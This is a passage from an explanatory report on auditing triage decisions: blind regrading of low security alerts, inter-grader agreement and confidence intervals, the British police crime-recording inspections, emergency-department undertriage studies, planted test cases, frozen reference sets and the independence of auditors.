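These tests also miss cases that nobody opened and alerts that started too low. In the invented month, 4,932 alerts began and ended as low. If 1% of them were real threats, the centre missed about 49 and could find them only by opening the alerts.

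## Regrading past cases and planting test cases

In blind regrading, someone reopens a sample of low alerts and labels each one again without seeing its original label. A security centre needs this to estimate how many of its low alerts were real threats, because statistical tests on a log can't show it. Regrading can catch cases that started too low as well as cases that somebody lowered.

### Choosing and preparing the cases

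If a centre closed 9,000 alerts as low last year, an auditor can regrade 300 of them chosen at random and use the results to estimate how many mistakes there are among the other 8,700. Choosing odd-looking alerts instead would probably uncover more mistakes, but the auditor couldn't use them to make that estimate.

The auditor can still look harder where mistakes are likely. Say 500 of the 9,000 alerts started higher and an analyst lowered them, while the other 8,500 arrived as low. A plain random sample would include only about 17 of the 500, so the auditor could draw 150 from each group. If 30 of the 150 lowered alerts (20%) and 6 of the 150 others (4%) deserved a higher label, the estimate for the whole year is

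500 × 20% + 8,500 × 4% = 440 alerts, or 4.9%

Simply adding up the sample would give 36 out of 300, or 12%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many lowered alerts.

Graders need each case file as it stood when the analyst chose the label. For the payroll alert, they should see the foreign login, the 4,000 copied files and the travel booking, but not the label, the analyst's name, the stated reason ("clerk is travelling") or what the payroll manager said on Monday. A careful grader could still find the mistake from the dates on the booking.

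A file can reveal its alert level even after the auditor removes the label. Analysts investigate high alerts and do little work on low ones, so a thin file probably belongs to a low alert. Auditors can reduce this problem by cutting off every file at the same stage and mixing in some alerts that ended as high.

Sometimes a file lacks a fact that the analyst could have checked in a minute. Graders should record this separately from a wrong label, because the label may have fit the known facts even though the analyst knew too little to close the case.

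### Measuring agreement between two graders

Two graders should label every case independently, since one grader's mistakes are hard to distinguish from the analysts'. Suppose they produce these results for the plain random sample of 300:

| | Grader B: low | Grader B: higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: low | 273 | 9 | 282 |
| Grader A: higher | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 279 | 21 | 300 |

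They agree on 285 cases, or 95%. But both think that nearly every case is low, so they would often agree by luck. If grader A had picked 18 cases out of a hat and grader B had picked 21, they would still have agreed on about 88% of the sample:

(18/300 × 21/300) + (282/300 × 279/300) ≈ 0.878

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

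κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.59 is only moderate. It isn't higher because the graders agreed on only 12 of the 27 cases in the table that at least one of them thought too low.

Kappa also depends on how rare the errors are. If each grader had put half the cases in the higher group, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. An auditor should therefore publish the table as well as the kappa. When graders choose among four labels, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between low and critical more heavily than one between low and medium.

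The auditor should calculate kappa before the graders discuss any cases. A third grader, who also can't see the first label, then settles the 15 disputes. If the third grader decides that three of those alerts deserved a higher label, the final count is 12 + 3 = 15 undertriaged alerts. If most of the disputes arose because graders read the same phrase in the labelling rule differently, the company should probably rewrite that phrase before it blames any analyst.

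### What 15 errors in 300 cases means

Fifteen out of 300 is 5%, but another random sample might have contained 10 errors or 20. One standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval. For a share p in a sample of n, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 300, the limits are about 3.1% and 8.1%. Among 9,000 low alerts, that means roughly 275 to 730 that deserved a higher label.

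If the auditor regraded 1,200 alerts, four times as many, and again found a 5% error rate, the interval would shrink only to about 3.9% to 6.4%. The interval also leaves out mistakes made in the regrading itself. A grader who wrongly raises 2% of correctly labelled alerts would add about six false errors to the 15 real ones in a sample of 300.

If the graders check 300 alerts and find no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for the error rate. The pile could still contain around 90 undertriaged alerts.

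A centre with an error rate of 5% can also have a poor record on serious threats. If 450 of the 9,000 low alerts deserved a higher label, and the centre correctly gave a higher label to 900 others, it undertriaged a third of the alerts that needed a stronger response. The auditor has to regrade a sample of the higher alerts as well to calculate that share.

### The British crime-recording inspections

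Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, audited all 43 forces in 2014. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) describes how auditors listened to calls from the public (some lasted more than 45 minutes), decided which crimes the police should have recorded under national rules, and checked whether they had.

HMIC took its sample from the year to October 2013, before it announced the inspection, so that forces couldn't change their behaviour in response. It chose incidents by the code police first gave them. If a caller reported a burglary and an officer later closed it as a "suspicious incident", a sample drawn by closing code could have missed it.

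| How the report reached the police | Crimes they should have recorded | Share they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| As an incident, usually by phone | 6,081 | 81% |
| Directly to a crime-recording centre | 799 | 98% |
| On separate systems, often in specialist departments | 912 | 55% |

HMIC estimated from the first two routes that police nationally recorded 81% of reported crimes, give or take two percentage points. It concluded that they were failing to record more than 800,000 reported crimes a year. Police recorded 89% of burglaries but only 74% of sexual offences and 67% of violent crimes.

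When police did record a crime, they chose the right offence 96% of the time. The main problem in these forces was therefore crimes that went unrecorded, rather than the kind of relabelling that investigators described in Washington. A reviewer who searched the crime records for suspiciously mild offences would have missed most of the undertriage.

HMIC also regraded 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime of violence, robbery or rape. Police may cancel a crime only if they have further verifiable information that no crime took place. HMIC judged 664 of the cancellations (20%) wrong, including 220 of rapes. In more than 800 cases it found no evidence that anyone had told the victim. All 63 decisions it reviewed in Gwent were correct, but 49 of the 88 in Hampshire were wrong. HMIC often traced such differences between forces to the wide range of people who could cancel a crime, each with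 their own understanding of the rules.

Experts outside the audit team reviewed the auditors' decisions, and forces could challenge them. If the two sides couldn't agree, a senior HMIC official decided after consulting the national crime registrar. This is a sensible way to settle disputes, but forces have little reason to challenge decisions that wrongly clear them, so the final figures may slightly understate the errors.

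HMIC learned from regrading how many crimes were missing, but not why. Many officers alleged in a survey that pressure to perform had distorted recording, but none came forward with firm evidence. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules.

### How much recording has improved

In August 2025 the inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimated in *How effectively do the police record crime?* that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, leaving about 285,000 crimes a year unrecorded. It also checked for the opposite mistake and found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded. Some staff had recorded crimes just in case.

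A rule change may account for some of the improvement. Since May 2023, when a victim reports stalking or harassment along with another crime by the same person, police usually have to record only one of them, so they have fewer crimes to miss. In *What we found*, a 2024 review, the Office for Statistics Regulation treats results from before and after the change as not comparable. But HMICFRS had already measured 92.9% in 2021–22, so most of the rise since 2014 came before the new rule.

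Some forces improved and then declined. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crime in 2016 but 85.6% at its next inspection, and Devon and Cornwall fell from 93.4% to 84%. Inspections are three to five years apart, so a force can get much worse before anyone outside notices.

The national figure also covers mainly incidents in which inspectors expected to find a crime. In a separate check, HMICFRS reviewed 2,242 incidents that police had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person or group. It found 777 crimes, of which police had recorded 403 (52%). Half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment. In one case, young people threw eggs at the house of a man with learning disabilities and banged on his windows until he was afraid to go out.

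These closed incidents are the nearest equivalent to a security centre's low alerts, and the result is far worse than 94.8%. In 2014 HMIC had left antisocial behaviour out of its audit, partly because older data suggested that only about 3% of these incidents should have been recorded as crimes. That 3% estimate covered a broader group of incidents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an auditor who samples only where errors seem likely can miss many errors elsewhere.

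For 2025–27, HMICFRS plans to concentrate on vulnerable victims and weak areas such as antisocial behaviour, and to fully audit a force only if it has concerns about that force. This should find more of the worst mistakes, but a sample chosen this way can't easily be used to update the national figure. Police crime figures as a whole still lack accredited status because of concerns about how forces record crime, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026).

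### Judging triage from later care

Nurses had assigned each of 5.3 million emergency visits a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. There were too many files to reread, so Sax and colleagues wrote rules to infer the right level from the care each patient went on to receive.

| Nurse's level | Undertriage if the patient then had, for example |
|---|---|
| 2 | A life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube and ventilator |
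| 3 | The same, or a less drastic intervention such as ventilation through a mask |
| 4 | Admission to hospital, or more than one type of test or treatment |
| 5 | Any test or treatment on the list, such as a blood test or an X-ray |

Under these rules, 3.3% of visits were undertriaged and 28.9% overtriaged. The team judged about a third of the undertriage serious enough to call meaningful, including stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and Black patients were about 18% more likely than White patients to receive too low a level, after adjustment for other factors.

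The 3.3% is low because most emergency department visitors aren't critically ill. Among patients who needed a life-saving intervention within the first hour, 61% were assigned too low a level. Most of those were put at level 2 instead of level 1, but 14% of the whole group were put at level 3 or below.

To check the rules, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 random records without seeing the computer's classifications, and agreed with them 96% of the time. This is good evidence about mistriage in general but much weaker evidence about undertriage, because 200 random visits would include only about seven undertriaged patients, and the reviewers and the rules disagreed on about eight records.

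Later care is an imperfect guide to what the nurse should have done. About 24,000 level 3 patients counted as undertriaged because they received one of a group of urgent drugs, and half of them received concentrated sugar solution. Some may have arrived with dangerously low blood sugar, while others may have developed it in the waiting room.

The opposite error is also possible. If a nurse gives a patient too low a level and the doctors also miss the illness, the patient receives no urgent treatment, so the rules would count the nurse's label as correct.

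Newer studies report very different rates, partly because they define the right label differently. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 review, gives an undertriage rate of 23.6% in its authors' own setting, about seven times the rate Sax and colleagues found for the same triage scale. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* lists rates from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest may come from counting only cases that involved harm.

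*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many researchers use death or admission to intensive care as the standard. But a patient can die without having needed urgent treatment. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) cites a comparison of three triage systems in which 12.4%, 6.3% and 0.8% of patients in the least urgent category died in hospital. Some of those patients may have been undertriaged, and others may have been already near the end of life, when a faster response would have changed little.

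The same label can also mean different risks for different people. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 stays at one US hospital. Patients aged 80 and over were almost twice as likely to die or need intensive care as patients aged 18 to 64 at the same triage levels. An auditor who checked only the overall error rate could miss this difference.

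Giving more weight to early facts can reduce hindsight bias. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) combines later care with vital signs and pain scores from the first two hours, which are closer to what the triage nurse could see.

Human graders have the same problem if they know how a case ended. OpenAI could test its new referral criteria fairly on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account by removing the names, mixing the account's conversations with others that reviewers considered in June 2025, and giving them all to graders who don't recognise the case. If the graders referred the attacker's account but also half the harmless ones, the referral would be much weaker evidence that the new criteria work.

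### Planted cases

Regrading depends on graders who can recognise a threat, whereas with a planted case the tester knows the right label in advance. At many airports, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software tells the screener it was a test if they raise the alarm, and records a miss if they let the bag through.

A security centre could plant 50 staged intrusions among a year's alerts. If analysts escalated 40 of them, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The tester should start each case as early in the process as possible, for example with a staged login instead of a ready-made alert. If the case never reaches an analyst, a detection or suppression rule may have stopped it. Someone who holds the list of planted cases must be ready to step in before an analyst locks a real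 employee's account. The tester should remove the planted cases from the centre's statistics.

The result applies only to the kinds of threat the tester planted. In the earlier example of AI training, a tester who planted only loud attacks would have given the analysts a perfect score, even though they missed 60% of the quiet ones.

US nuclear plants test classification in drills. During an emergency, staff must classify its severity on a fixed scale, notify authorities outside the plant within 15 minutes of declaring it, and recommend how to protect the public. For the Drill and Exercise Performance indicator, plants score whether staff did each of these accurately and on time. The indicator is still in use, and under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a procedure that took effect on 1 July, inspectors must check the scores that plants submit.

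Under the procedure, inspectors watch the exercise, held every two years, and keep any weaknesses they notice to themselves until the plant has finished its own critique and its managers have reviewed it. This lets inspectors see whether the plant would have found the weaknesses without help. If the person running the drill prompts a participant, the plant may fail that part of the indicator. Inspectors can also seek a repeat exercise if the same staff recently practised much of the same scenario.

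Even so, everyone at the plant knows it is a drill, whereas airport screeners and security analysts don't know which cases are tests unless something reveals it, such as an odd file name or a colleague who has seen the same case. An auditor can check for this by comparing how often analysts catch planted and real threats. If they catch 95% of planted intrusions, but regrading suggests they catch only 65% of similar real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests. Planted threats also make threats seem more common, which may keep people more alert.

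### A fixed set of reference cases

Two graders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. By 2002, many NASA engineers and managers would probably have agreed that foam strikes were a maintenance issue, and their kappa would have been high. If graders work in the same organisation as the people they check, both groups' standards may have drifted in the same direction.

A reference set can reveal this. The company chooses, say, 200 past cases, freezes the files, and has its current staff label them again every year. The cases never change, so if the labels do, the change must come from the staff, their tools or the rules. Suppose the results are as follows:

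| Year | Reference cases labelled high or critical | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | |
| 2 | 58 | −2 |
| 3 | 55 | −3 |
| 4 | 52 | −3 |
| 5 | 48 | −4 |

Over four years, 14 cases dropped out of the high and critical group and only two moved into it. If cases were equally likely to move either way, the chance of at least 14 of the 16 dropping would be about 1 in 480. No single year looks alarming, and comparing one month with the next would show almost nothing. A control chart of the centre's ordinary alerts might also show fewer high labels, but it wouldn't show whether analysts had become more lenient or attacks had become milder.

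Analysts are sometimes right to lower a case, such as when the company has since blocked that type of attack. The company should then record the new correct label and the reason for it, and keep the old label beside them. A reference set would also have helped with the British rule change. If inspectors had applied the old and new rules to the same calls, they could have measured how much of the rise in recording accuracy came from the rule change.

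Staff may remember the cases, so the auditor should change details such as names and dates and mix the cases into normal work. With an AI triage program, this is a problem only if the cases get into its training data. The company can rerun the whole set whenever it changes the model, which would catch a sudden drop like the one Tsegai and colleagues saw when they switched AIDA to a different small model.

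### Who the auditors answer to

An auditor whose boss wants low numbers can bias any of these methods without falsifying grades, for example by drawing the sample from a good month or settling every dispute in the analysts' favour. The replacement for Washington's closed review unit will face that risk because it will be part of the police chief's executive office.

Police forces in England and Wales also have their own auditors, but outside inspectors check the results. HMIC recommended that the registrar who rules on crime recording in each force report directly to the deputy chief constable. One force told the Office for Statistics Regulation that it keeps a "sterile corridor" between the staff who record crime and those who monitor performance. All nine forces the regulator spoke to said inspections had been instrumental in improving their recording. Forces have some reason to say this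 to a regulator, but the measured improvement supports their claim.

American nuclear regulation is moving towards more self-assessment. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plants will lead the mock attacks that test their security, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will observe instead of leading them. The article also reports that the commission is retiring its separate inspection procedure for changes to security plans and will inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two.

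For reactor safety more broadly, NRC staff proposed changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, and in March 2026 the commission approved a leaner programme, citing the industry's sustained performance. A good record is a fair reason to inspect less, but with fewer inspections, any decline will take longer to notice. A plant that designs its own mock attack may also unintentionally avoid the weaknesses it would least like to find.

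An organisation that can't afford to have outsiders audit every case can ask one to regrade a small random sample of the cases its own auditors have graded. If the internal auditors found errors in 2% of those cases and the outsider finds them in 8%, the organisation should stop relying on the internal figure until it knows why the two differ.
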